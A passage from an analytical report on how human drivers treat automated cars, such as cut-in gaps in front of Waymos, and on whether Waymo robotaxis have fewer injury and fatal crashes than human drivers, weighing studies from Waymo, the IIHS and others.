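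Soni and colleagues removed the difference in driving by using the same professional driver in every run. Their "self-driving" car was a Toyota Prius with a fake lidar on the roof and a sticker on the side. The driver held the bottom of the steering wheel to hide his hands and make the car look automated. In July 2020, 18 men drove their own cars alongside it on a quiet, straight road near Rozenburg in the Netherlands.

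In one test, each man waited beside the road while the Prius approached at 40 km/h, and lowered his hand when he would no longer have pulled out in front of it. The men were willing to accept significantly smaller gaps when the Prius looked automated.

Before the last three "self-driving" runs, some of the men read that the car drove very safely and could predict what others would do. Their average gap fell from 8.8 seconds to 7.6, a difference of about 14 metres at 40 km/h. The others read that the car sometimes failed to detect its surroundings, and their gap barely changed, from 6.7 seconds to 6.5. The participants said they felt safe anyway because somebody in the Prius could take over.

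The men also pulled in closer to the "self-driving" Prius after overtaking it. They left an average of 1.3 seconds once they had read that it was safe, compared with 1.7 seconds when they had read nothing. But they didn't follow it more closely overall. Half kept a longer headway behind it than behind the ordinary Prius, and half kept a shorter one. The satellite positioning was accurate only to about four metres, which a car covers in a quarter of a second at 60 km/h, so the researchers could have missed a small difference.

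Soni and colleagues explain the contrast by who is responsible for keeping a safe distance. A driver following another car is responsible for it, while a driver who pulls out in front leaves it to the car behind. People who trust an automated car to brake would therefore leave less room when pulling out in front of it, but not when following it.

The experiment shows that a sticker and a fake sensor can change drivers' decisions even when the car behaves identically. It is weaker evidence about ordinary traffic, because the participants were all men, mostly with technical backgrounds, and the researchers had told them how to recognise the automated version. In the first test, they also signalled when they would pull out rather than actually pulling out. Drivers in a hurry may also behave differently. In a German simulator study that Soni and colleagues cite, 17 drivers under time pressure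 were more likely to go in front of an automated car than a human-driven one.

### Following automated cars in ordinary traffic

Volunteers know that researchers are watching them, so recordings of ordinary traffic are a useful check. *Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on the Car-Following Behavior of Human Drivers* (2023) combines recordings by Lyft's automated cars with an older traffic dataset called NGSIM. Human drivers kept shorter and less variable headways behind the automated cars. Alhuraish and colleagues report that Wen and colleagues (2022) also found shorter headways behind Waymos in recordings Waymo published.

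*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) dates the NGSIM data to 2005 and 2006, long before anyone could have followed a robotaxi. The Lyft study adjusted for data source, road type, lane and time of day. Without those adjustments, a change in driving habits over 15 years could look like a reaction to automation.

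Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026), in *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, worked on a much larger scale. They combined several datasets, including Waymo's and Lyft's, and cut them into more than ten million pieces of four seconds each. They then fitted a standard formula for how one driver follows another to each piece. When both cars hold the same speed, the gap the driver wants is:

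desired gap = smallest gap + speed × desired headway

The table gives the average fitted values for human drivers.

| Fitted value | Behind an automated car | Behind a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Desired headway | 1.01 s | 1.35 s |
| Smallest gap | 0.39 m | 2.43 m |
| Preferred speed | 49 km/h | 79 km/h |

At 40 km/h, these averages give a desired gap of about 11.6 metres behind an automated car and 17.4 metres behind a human-driven one, a noticeable difference of nearly six metres.

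But the drivers in the two columns probably weren't on the same kinds of road. Preferred speed was 30 km/h lower behind the automated cars, which is too large a drop to be a reaction to automation. The human pairs came mainly from a freeway dataset and from Lyft's recordings in cities and suburbs. Among those pairs, the fitted braking rates were lower on the freeway than in Lyft's data. Lyu and colleagues warn that differences between automated and human-driven cars in such recordings partly reflect the roads where researchers collected them.

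They also caution against interpreting the fitted values as drivers' actual preferences. For example, the fitted value for the smallest gap behind automated cars is 39 centimetres, but hardly anybody means to stop that close to the car in front.

A driving simulator avoids this problem because researchers can put both kinds of car on the same road. Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2026) used one in *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles* and fitted the same kind of formula. Drivers again appeared to want shorter headways behind automated cars and to stop closer to them. Apart from the Dutch experiment, the evidence is fairly consistent that people follow automated cars a little more closely, but there is no trustworthy estimate of how much more closely they follow Waymos.

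### Cutting in front of a Waymo

In May 2026, Alhuraish and colleagues published the most direct evidence on cut-ins. They searched 25,906 clips from Waymo's recordings, each about nine seconds long, in which the Waymo travelled at 18 km/h or more for at least five seconds. From the same clips, they also included cut-ins in front of other human drivers within 75 metres of the Waymo.

A program counted a lane change as a cut-in if it met eight conditions. The merging vehicle couldn't be a parked one and had to be moving at 7 km/h or more. It had to cross from the next lane, reach a sideways speed of at least 0.3 metres per second, and complete the move in between half a second and six seconds. Its front bumper had to be within 25 metres of the car it was merging in front of when it crossed. It had to end up ahead of that car and within 1.5 metres of the centre of its lane. The researchers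 measured the gap at the moment of crossing, from the merging vehicle's rear bumper to the front bumper of the car behind.

| Measure | In front of a Waymo | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Median gap, car behind at 40–65 km/h | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Gaps of 5–10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| Gaps of 10 m or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |
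| Median speed of merging car | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |

The difference in median gaps is almost certainly not due to chance, but it is modest. If you picked one cut-in of each kind at random, the gap in front of the Waymo would be shorter about 57% of the time.

People usually need more room at higher speeds, and the drivers who cut in front of Waymos were going faster. This may be because the researchers required the Waymo to keep moving in each clip but not the cars around it, some of which may have been crawling in a queue. They therefore repeated the comparison using only cases in which the car behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h, which left 291 cut-ins in front of Waymos and 1,007 in front of human drivers. The difference shrank only slightly, from 1.99 metres to 1.74.

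At 50 km/h, the speed-matched gaps amount to about 0.54 seconds in front of a Waymo and 0.67 seconds in front of a human driver. If the merging driver is also doing 50 km/h and immediately brakes hard, a car behind that can brake equally hard must start braking within that time to avoid a collision. A human driver who needs 0.9 seconds to react would be too slow in both cases. A car that can respond in about half a second could avoid the collision in both cases, but the shorter gap would leave it almost no time to spare.

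Gaps under five metres were rarer in front of Waymos than in front of human drivers, though drivers deliberately taking advantage of Waymos might be expected to squeeze into the tightest spaces. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that the Waymo's reliable braking prevents such gaps, but they measured the gap as the other car crossed into the lane, so the Waymo would have had to slow before then. A simpler explanation is that more of the cut-ins in front of human drivers happened in slow traffic, where people merge into small spaces. The researchers give only the median gap for the speed-matched cases, so we can't tell whether this explains the difference.

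So most drivers didn't cut in front of Waymos in an unusually dangerous way. That fits the lane-change study by Chung and colleagues, which found no sign of hostility towards Waymos.

### Is the two-metre difference real?

Some results in the cut-in study contradict each other. Alhuraish and colleagues define the minimum distance as the smallest bumper-to-bumper distance at any point in the lane change, so it shouldn't be larger than the gap at the moment of crossing. But the median minimum distance is 12.10 metres in front of Waymos and 13.21 metres in front of human drivers, while the median gaps are 7.58 and 9.57 metres. The researchers may have measured one distance between the cars' centres and the other between their bumpers. That would add about a car's length, which fits the Waymo figures better than the human ones. The exact gaps deserve caution until the researchers explain the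 discrepancy, which is larger than the two-metre difference between the gaps for Waymos and human drivers.

The lane changes also look too short. Their median duration was 0.6 seconds for both groups, barely above the half-second minimum. The researchers started timing when the car crossed into the lane, so the durations exclude the start of the manoeuvre. Even so, the program may have counted some cars that were only drifting near a lane line.

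The researchers' account of speed is also hard to accept. Drivers who cut in front of a Waymo were typically 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo, compared with 3.8 km/h for those who cut in front of a human driver. Alhuraish and colleagues call this a higher closing speed and count it as evidence of exploitation. But the merging car is in front, so the gap grows when it is faster. In 91.4% of the cut-ins in front of Waymos, there was no closing speed.

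The difference in gaps nearly disappears once the cars' speeds are taken into account. If both cars keep their speeds for two seconds after a typical cut-in, the gap grows from 7.58 metres to about 11.4 in front of a Waymo, and from 9.57 metres to about 11.7 in front of a human driver. These figures are approximate because they combine separate medians, but they suggest that many drivers pulled in sooner because they were already going faster than the Waymo. That is ordinary overtaking, and a car that keeps to the speed limit gets overtaken a lot. A fairer comparison would use human drivers who also keep to the limit.

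The paper's worked example is a more dangerous cut-in, in which a driver pulled in front of a Waymo and braked. The gap fell from 12 metres to five, with a time-to-collision of 1.1 seconds. Alhuraish and colleagues call this case representative, but only 61 of the 706 cut-ins had any closing speed when the car crossed into the lane.

Waymo's long following distance may also produce short gaps, as the researchers acknowledge. If a human driver leaves 23 metres behind the car ahead, someone who moves a 4.5-metre car into the middle of that space leaves 9.25 metres at each end. If a Waymo leaves 28 metres, the merging driver can move in 7.5 metres in front of it and still have 16 metres ahead. The second driver chose a larger space, but the program records a smaller gap. To find out whether people squeeze into smaller spaces in front of Waymos, researchers would have to measure the whole space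 between the two cars already in the lane.

The number of cut-ins could be more revealing than their size. The program found 4.5 times as many in front of human drivers as in front of Waymos. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that the Waymo's long following distance gives people fewer chances to cut in, but a longer gap should give them more. The likelier reason is that each clip contains one Waymo and several other cars. If the average clip had ten suitable human-driven cars, drivers cut in front of the Waymo more than twice as often as in front of the average human-driven car. The researchers don't report how many suitable cars there were, so readers can't calculate the actual rate.

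One recommendation is that automated cars on highways keep a larger buffer to allow for gaps about two metres shorter. That would give a Waymo more time to react, but if long gaps attract cut-ins, it would also lead to more of them.

### How old the recordings are

*Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (Zhang, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports that Waymo has published the same 103,354 clips since 2021, adding only details such as better maps. Waymo recorded them before 2021 in San Francisco, Mountain View, Los Angeles, Detroit, Seattle and Phoenix. So the cut-in study, published in 2026, describes how human drivers treated Waymos more than four years before the company made them more assertive.

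Most of those cars probably had a person behind the wheel. Zhang and colleagues don't say, but before 2021 Waymo had opened its driverless service only in the Phoenix suburbs. Like the participants in the Dutch experiment, a driver who looked at a Waymo in San Francisco would have seen somebody who could sound the horn or take over.

Drivers may leave less room today than in the recordings if they become bolder with practice, or they may be more careful now that the cars take their turn.

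Waymo also smooths the recordings. Its software estimates each vehicle's position at a given moment from what the sensors detected before and after it, which makes the tracks less jittery but can hide sudden movements. To check the results against real traffic, Zhang and colleagues filmed driverless robotaxis in Phoenix from a helicopter in January 2023.

When a queue set off at a green light, a robotaxi crossed the junction about two seconds after the human-driven car ahead. That was quicker than any Waymo in the published recordings, although the helicopter footage included only seven such cases. The published data also contain too few short headways and abrupt stops. Human drivers look slow in them as well, with the second car in a queue crossing 2.89 seconds after the first, compared with 2.31 seconds in a 2005 study that used traffic cameras.

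Zhang and colleagues couldn't tell how much of this came from smoothing and how much from newer software or differences between cities. They also compared human drivers setting off behind a robotaxi and found no significant difference between the helicopter footage and Waymo's data, but the helicopter footage had only ten cases.

Smoothing alone doesn't explain why gaps would be shorter in front of Waymos, because it affects human drivers on both sides of the comparison. But a Waymo measures its own position much more accurately than the positions of other cars, which may be partly hidden from its sensors. The gap when a driver cuts in front of a Waymo therefore depends on only one estimated position, compared with two when both drivers are human. An error of a metre or so in estimating where cars begin and end could account for much of the difference in gaps.

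### What would settle it

None of these studies shows whether drivers leave less room as they get used to Waymos. Rahmani and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no large dataset follows people's behaviour around automated cars as the cars become more common.

Researchers could fill this gap by filming the same streets repeatedly while the share of Waymos rises. Driving habits change for other reasons too, so the useful figure is:

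change specific to Waymos = change in gap in front of Waymos − change in gap in front of human drivers

Suppose drivers on a San Francisco street leave a median of 7.5 metres in front of Waymos and 9.3 metres in front of human drivers. Two years later they leave 6.5 and 9.0 metres. The gap has shrunk by 1.0 metre in front of Waymos and by 0.3 metres in front of human drivers, so the explanation for the 0.7-metre difference has to involve Waymos.

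Learning wouldn't be the only possible explanation, because Waymo might have updated its software in between. Filming in Denver or Tampa as well would help, because drivers there have had far less practice with the same cars. If San Franciscans crowd the cars more than Denver drivers do, and the difference fades as Denver drivers gain experience, learning becomes the best explanation.

The researchers would also have to allow for changes in the mix of cars people meet. In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), 63 people drove on a simulated motorway where between 20% and 80% of the other vehicles were automated trucks. As the share of automated trucks rose, the proportion of following time that drivers spent within 1.5 seconds of the vehicle ahead fell from 28.5% to 18.1%.

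As the share of trucks in traffic rose, drivers followed each kind of vehicle just as before, but they seemed more cautious overall because they spent more time behind trucks, where they always left more room. They spent 8% of their following time behind trucks at the lowest share and 48% at the highest. The totals fit drivers who follow within 1.5 seconds about 31% of the time behind other vehicles and 5% of the time behind trucks, whatever the mix. An average for all traffic in San Francisco could mislead in the same way, so researchers should measure the gaps in front of Waymos and in front of human drivers separately and compare them.

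A second experiment could test whether people react to the belief that a car is automated or to the way it drives. A researcher could drive a white Jaguar around San Francisco with a dummy sensor on the roof only on some days, keeping the same speed and following distance throughout. If people cut in closer only when the sensor is on, they are reacting to the belief that the car is automated. If they cut in equally close with or without it, and closer than they do to other drivers, the long following distance or the steady speed is the likelier cause. This would repeat the Dutch experiment on busy streets, with drivers who know real Waymos and don't know they are being studied.

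Neither project would need an enormous amount of data. Researchers would need about 310 cut-ins of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one Alhuraish and colleagues reported. Their clips contain roughly 11 cut-ins in front of a Waymo per hour of driving. Ordinary driving probably has fewer, because Waymo selected clips with plenty of interaction. But even at one an hour, its Californian fleet would record enough in less than a day. The cars' sensors also measure the gaps that drivers leave in front of each other, so Waymo could publish both sets of gaps by city and month.

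## Are Waymos in fewer crashes than human drivers?

Waymos are in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on city streets. Waymo estimates 82% fewer, and the IIHS, using a different method, estimates 81% fewer. There is much less evidence about deaths, or about whether the more assertive driving style has made the cars safer or more dangerous.

### How the comparison works

Waymo compares its crash rate with that of human drivers on a web page called the safety hub, which it updates about every three months. It takes its crashes from reports that NHTSA has required since 2021 under a rule called the Standing General Order, and its miles from its own records. For human drivers, it uses police records for crashes and state traffic estimates for miles, both from the counties where its cars operate.

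Crash records for robotaxis and human drivers don't cover the same kinds of crashes. Robotaxi companies have had to report contacts so slight that hardly any human driver would call the police. In 41% of the collisions Waymo has reported with other vehicles or objects, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile per hour (1.6 km/h). Human drivers, meanwhile, don't report even all injury crashes to the police, and NHTSA estimates that 32% go unreported.

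Waymo deals with this partly by comparing only crashes that injured someone, seriously injured someone or set off an airbag. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes:

estimated injury crashes = police-reported injury crashes ÷ 0.68

The correction for unreported crashes adds 47% to the human injury-crash rate. Without it, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. The correction uses a national estimate, which Waymo acknowledges may not fit each of its cities. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

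The comparison also has to cover similar roads. Waymo leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven few miles, and adjusts the human crash rate for the parts of each city its cars use most. Suppose human drivers have eight injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown, for an average of 3.2. If Waymos do 60% of their driving downtown, human drivers on the same routes would average 5.6. A Waymo fleet with one injury crash per million miles would then have a rate 69% below the 3.2 average and 82% below the 5.6 average.

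Waymo can't adjust its crash comparison for time of day because the state traffic estimates are annual averages. This may bias the comparison against Waymo, since crash rates are generally higher late at night and robotaxis run all night.

Comparisons can also go wrong by confusing crashes with crashed vehicles. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles driven, but the average vehicle was in 3.3 crashes per million miles it drove. Waymo's crash rate should be compared with the second figure, because it counts every crash that involves a Waymo, whoever else was in it. Using the first would make Waymos look almost twice as dangerous as they are.

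### Waymo's own figures

For each kind of crash, Waymo publishes the percentage reduction and the number of crashes avoided. Together these give the number of crashes Waymo had and the number expected of human drivers. By June 2026 it reported 841 fewer injury crashes, a reduction of 82.12%. Dividing 841 by 0.8212 gives 1,024 crashes expected of human drivers, and subtracting 841 leaves 183 for Waymo. The table shows both counts for four releases, with Waymo's first in each cell.

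| Data up to | Million miles | Injury crashes | Airbag crashes | Serious-injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 127.2 | 94 / 505 | 39 / 212 | 3 / 30 |
| December 2025 | 170.7 | 122 / 666 | 48 / 278 | 3 / 38 |
| March 2026 | 220.6 | 156 / 863 | 66 / 371 | 3 / 50 |
| June 2026 | 271.3 | 183 / 1,024 | 80 / 437 | 3 / 58 |

The reduction in injury crashes has stayed between 81% and 82% while Waymo's total distance more than doubled. There is a reduction in every city with enough miles to judge, from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. Atlanta joined the comparison in 2026. After more than 5.4 million miles there, Waymo (2026) reported 86% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

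The reductions are largest in single-vehicle crashes and in collisions between vehicles at junctions. Waymos had two single-vehicle injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 72, and 15 injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, compared with about 404. They were in seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected, and nine that injured cyclists, compared with 65. They do worst in rear-end collisions, which make up nearly half of their injury crashes.

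Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan, said in Waymo's announcement that the company now drives enough miles for direct comparisons with human crash rates, and that consistent results across cities strengthen the conclusions. Flannagan isn't fully independent of Waymo, since she helped write a checklist for such studies with its researchers, but the crash counts support her.

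### Three serious crashes

Waymo's reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers has grown with every data release, from 90% in September 2025 to 92% in December, 94% the following March and 95% in June. The number of Waymos in such crashes stayed at three throughout. The percentage grew because the cars drove more miles, which raised the number of crashes expected of human drivers over the same distance from 30 to 58.

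Waymo had only three serious crashes, so chance could have affected the result a lot. If Waymo repeated the same driving, it might have one serious crash or eight. The true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. Three more serious crashes would have lowered the published figure from 95% to 90%. Even an 85% reduction would be large, but a difference as small as that between 92% and 95% could easily be due to chance.

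Waymo's count of serious-injury crashes could also rise later, because Waymo relies on police reports to decide whether an injury was serious. If it hasn't obtained the report before publishing, it marks the crash as unknown, which is most likely for recent crashes. Human drivers would have had about 28 serious-injury crashes over the miles Waymo added between September 2025 and June 2026. Waymo has recorded none over those miles, so a few late additions would still leave it well below the human estimate.

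### The insurers' count

To make the human and robotaxi records comparable, Waymo adds unreported crashes to the human record. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study, starts from the same federal reports but removes the robotaxi crashes that people wouldn't have reported.

The analysis started with 1,692 reports that robotaxi companies filed between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicate reports of the same event left 977 incidents. Excluding those that happened off public roads, those in which a person was driving, and those that weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate arm coming down on a car, left 736.

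The three researchers read the account of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known brand. At least two had to agree on the answer. They answered yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79, and counted both. Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved a Waymo with nobody driving. The table compares those 64 with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways.

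| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

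The Austin result is based on two crashes. If there had been only one, Waymo's rate there would have been 48% lower than the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than expected.

Given chance variation, the overall reduction could be anywhere between 60% and 75%. It also depends on which crashes the researchers counted. If they had counted only the crashes they were sure about, Waymo would have had 25 crashes and an 88% reduction, so including the uncertain ones was a cautious choice.

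In one respect, though, the count may be slightly low. Teoh and colleagues checked their judgments against the companies' mentions of police involvement. The percentages they give imply that the police were involved in roughly 180 of the 736 crashes, more than the 159 they counted as reported, although they suggest that the true number of reported crashes may be below their estimate. Police involvement doesn't always lead to a report, but if it did, and the shortfall applied equally to Waymo, its rate would be about 65% lower than the human rate instead of 68%.

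Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos had an injury crash rate 81% lower than that of human drivers, based on 14 Waymo crashes. They excluded seven more Waymo crashes with no recorded injury severity. If all crashes of unknown severity are counted as injury crashes, for both Waymos and human drivers, the reduction is 75%.

### Why San Francisco looks so different

The IIHS found that Waymos had 35% fewer crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. The difference is worth explaining because drivers in that city encounter more Waymos than almost anyone else.

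This is partly because the IIHS figure includes minor crashes, which are poorly recorded in California. Waymo (2025) explained in its hub's release notes that police data in the state systematically miss crashes that only damage property. The IIHS data fit that explanation, since injury crashes make up 53% of the human crashes recorded in the San Francisco area, compared with 29% in Phoenix. Arizona also asks drivers to report damage above $300, while California's threshold is $1,000, so the police in Phoenix hear about more small crashes. If many minor human crashes are missing from the San Francisco records, human drivers there look safer than they are. Waymo's injury crash rate in the IIHS study was 76% lower than that of human drivers, though this is based on five crashes.

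The two human benchmarks also cover different areas. The IIHS used the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding cities, while Waymo's cars were mostly in San Francisco itself. Waymo reweights its benchmark towards the streets its cars use and gets a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.27 for the IIHS. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the difference. Most of the rest is presumably because the IIHS benchmark covers a much larger region, not just dense city streets.

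Waymo's benchmark is probably closer to the driving its cars do, but such a large adjustment deserves some suspicion. A stricter comparison takes the IIHS's regional rate and corrects only for unreported crashes, which gives about 1.87 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate of 0.67 in San Francisco would still be 64% lower. Waymo therefore has an advantage there under either benchmark, though its size depends on which one is used.

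### Who did the counting

Waymo's staff wrote most of the research behind the hub, including the peer-reviewed 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* that compared 56.7 million rider-only miles with human benchmarks. Peer reviewers can check a method, but they don't normally audit a company's mileage. The IIHS study is independent in its judgments but uses Waymo's mileage, because no law requires robotaxi companies to report theirs nationally. Two of the study's authors also worked on the checklist with Waymo's researchers.

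Waymo's mileage figure would have to be very wrong to overturn the results. The company's crash rate would equal the human rate in the IIHS study only if its cars had driven about 16 million miles rather than 50 million. Its more recent figures are also consistent with its regulatory filings. The hub shows about 31 million miles added in California between April and June 2026, and Waymo told the state regulator that it drove 33.3 million in the following quarter.

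Unreported crashes are a more realistic worry, but NHTSA can investigate companies that fail to report, and a crash that injured someone or set off an airbag is hard to hide. Waymo would need to have concealed more than 800 injury crashes for its injury crash rate to match that of human drivers.

The Swiss Re studies compare liability insurance claims against Waymo with those against human drivers. Swiss Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), worked with Waymo on the comparison. Liability claims mostly concern crashes in which someone blames the insured driver. Waymo reports that over its first 3.8 million miles, it had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no bodily injury claims. Over 25 million miles, it had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims.

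The larger study also tested whether Waymo's advantage comes from comparing new, well-equipped cars with every old vehicle on the road. Against only human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%, almost the same as against all vehicles. But the study doesn't show how Waymo compares with a good driver. The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Teoh and colleagues note that a crash rate below the human average doesn't by itself make a robotaxi safe.

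### Easier roads

Another objection is that Waymos operate only in selected conditions. They drive only on mapped urban roads, as Quartz (2026) noted in reporting the analysts' reservations, and they operated mostly in places with little snow. The comparisons partly account for this by excluding human freeway crashes and using local data.

The comparisons don't fully account for where Waymos drive. In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour (40 km/h) or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. This suggests that Waymos did much more of their driving on slow streets, though nobody has the mileage by speed limit to confirm it. Crashes on slow streets tend to be less severe, which may explain some of Waymo's advantage in injuries in that study. Waymo's own benchmark should have less of this problem because it adjusts for the neighbourhoods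 where its cars drive.

Other differences may bias the comparison against Waymo. In the same study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo does more of its driving at night, when roads are riskier, the human crash rate is too low for a fair comparison.

### Empty cars

In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymos were empty when they crashed. An empty car has nobody inside to hurt, so it should be in fewer injury crashes even if it drives no better. Only property damage resulted from 25 of the 31 crashes with an empty Waymo, compared with 18 of the 33 with someone aboard.

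Empty seats explain some of Waymo's advantage over human drivers, but well under half of it. Six of the crashes with empty cars (19%) caused an injury or had an unknown outcome, compared with 15 of the crashes with occupied cars (45%). If the empty cars had carried passengers and 45% of their crashes had also fallen into this group, there would have been about 29 such crashes instead of 21. Counting the unknown outcomes, Waymo's rate would then be about 66% lower than the human rate instead of 75%.

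Airbag crashes are another check, because airbags go off in a hard enough crash whether or not anyone is aboard. Waymos were in 82% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, the same reduction as for injuries.

The empty miles weaken Waymo's September 2026 claim that at least 841 people had avoided injuries because of its cars more. The claim assumes that human drivers would otherwise have driven every mile. But Waymos in California drive 47.9% of their miles without a rider, and someone who drives their own car to dinner doesn't drive those extra miles. If that share applied everywhere and every passenger would otherwise have driven themselves, human drivers would have had about 534 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and the number avoided would fall from 841 to about 350. If the passengers would have taken an Uber, which also drives empty between fares, the number would be closer to Waymo's.

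### Deaths

David Zipper, a transport journalist, argues that robotaxis haven't driven far enough to show whether they reduce deaths. Fatal crashes are so rare that Waymo's first 50 million miles were too few to tell. In the areas and years that the IIHS studied, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have been in about 1.1 over 50 million miles. Waymo was in none, but an average human driver would have had a one-in-three chance of the same result.

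The distance Waymos must drive to show that they have a lower fatal crash rate than human drivers depends on how many fatal crashes they are in. For each number of crashes, the table gives the mileage at which an average human driver would have only a 5% chance of being in that few or fewer, using the IIHS rate.

| Fatal crashes involving a Waymo | Miles needed to conclude that the rate is lower |
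|---|---|
| 0 | 136 million |
| 1 | 215 million |
| 2 | 285 million |
| 3 | 352 million |

In January 2025, a speeding car hit vehicles waiting at a traffic light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another vehicle. The stationary Waymo could hardly have prevented the crash. The crash still belongs in Waymo's crash count because the human rate also includes drivers who were hit while waiting at a light. Excluding blameless crashes only for Waymo would bias the comparison in its favour. It would be just as misleading to treat this crash as evidence of bad driving.

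By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271 million miles. Its serious-injury category includes deaths, so it had been in at most three fatal crashes, unless one was still waiting for a police report. One fatal crash over that distance would be few enough to conclude that Waymo's rate is lower than the human rate, but two would be slightly too many. Waymo adds about 50 million miles a quarter, so it could exceed the mileage in even the last row around the end of 2026 if it has no more fatal crashes. The human rate is rough because it covers whole urban areas and every type of vehicle. Waymo doesn't yet claim a statistically significant reduction in deaths.

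Waymo has also simulated fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, replacing one of the human drivers with its software. Waymo says the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful because it tests the software directly in deadly situations. But the crashes all began with human mistakes, so the study doesn't measure deaths that might result from mistakes only a robotaxi would make.

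### Did assertive driving change the crash rate?

Waymo's managers said in 2025 that the more assertive style had made the cars safer, but didn't publish the evidence. Waymo's safety hub adds up all rider-only driving, so readers can see a change only by subtracting an older release from a newer one. The oldest release in the series above covers the 127 million miles Waymo had driven through September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025).

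| | Up to September 2025 | October 2025 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Million miles | 127.2 | 144.2 |
| Injury crashes | 94 | 89 |
| Injury crashes per million miles | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Reduction compared with human drivers | 81% | 83% |
| Airbag crashes | 39 | 41 |
| Airbag crashes per million miles | 0.31 | 0.28 |

Waymo added Atlanta to its totals only in 2026, so the second period includes all of the city's miles, even those driven before the period began. Without Atlanta, the injury rate for the second period would be 0.60.

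The injury rate fell by 17%, but the human benchmark for the same miles fell by about 9%, so Waymo seems to have moved towards safer streets. Relative to the benchmark, the rate fell by about 8%, which could easily be due to chance. With 94 crashes in one period and 89 in the other, the data are compatible with anything from a 38% fall in the crash rate per mile to a 12% rise. The true rate would have to rise by about 45% for there to be an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

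Raw crash rates can be misleading, as they are in San Francisco. Waymos there had 34 injury crashes in the first 38.8 million miles and 21 in the next 43.6 million, a drop of 45% per mile. The human benchmark for those miles also fell, from 7.9 crashes per million to about 5.6, probably because Waymo was expanding into quieter parts of the Bay Area. Relative to the benchmark, Waymo's rate fell about 23%, which could be luck, so the drop isn't strong evidence that assertive driving reduced crashes in the city where people noticed it most.

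September 2025 is also a late cutoff, because Waymo introduced the new driving style gradually and passengers had noticed it by May. More than 60% of the miles in the first period date from 2025, so many of the "before" miles were already driven in the new style. If half of them were, a true 26% rise in the crash rate would appear as a 12% rise. The data are therefore evidence against a large increase in injury crashes, but they can't confirm that the change made the cars safer.

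Comparing crash rates before and after the change wouldn't isolate its effect either. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes had already fallen from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. If the software kept improving, the rate would fall after the change even if the new style had no effect.

Waymo publishes its mileage by city and a dated list of individual crashes, so researchers could divide the data at an earlier date. An assertive car that takes smaller gaps might scrape more bumpers without injuring anyone, and minor collisions are common enough to reveal a change sooner. But they would be harder to study because on 16 June 2025, partway through the change, NHTSA stopped requiring companies to report many crashes with less than $1,000 of damage. A fall in reported minor crashes after that date could reflect the new rule.

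## Are cautious robotaxis hit more often by other drivers?

Other drivers don't seem to rear-end Waymos more often per mile than they rear-end human-driven cars. But Waymos avoid most other kinds of crash, so rear-end collisions make up a large part of the crashes they still have. In nearly all of these collisions, the other car hits the Waymo.

Critics worry that cautious driving causes these collisions. A driver following a Waymo towards a stop sign may expect it to roll through, glance left for cross traffic, and hit the Waymo when it stops completely. The same could happen when a Waymo brakes early for a pedestrian at the kerb, or passes up a gap in traffic that the driver behind would have taken.

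### The early test cars

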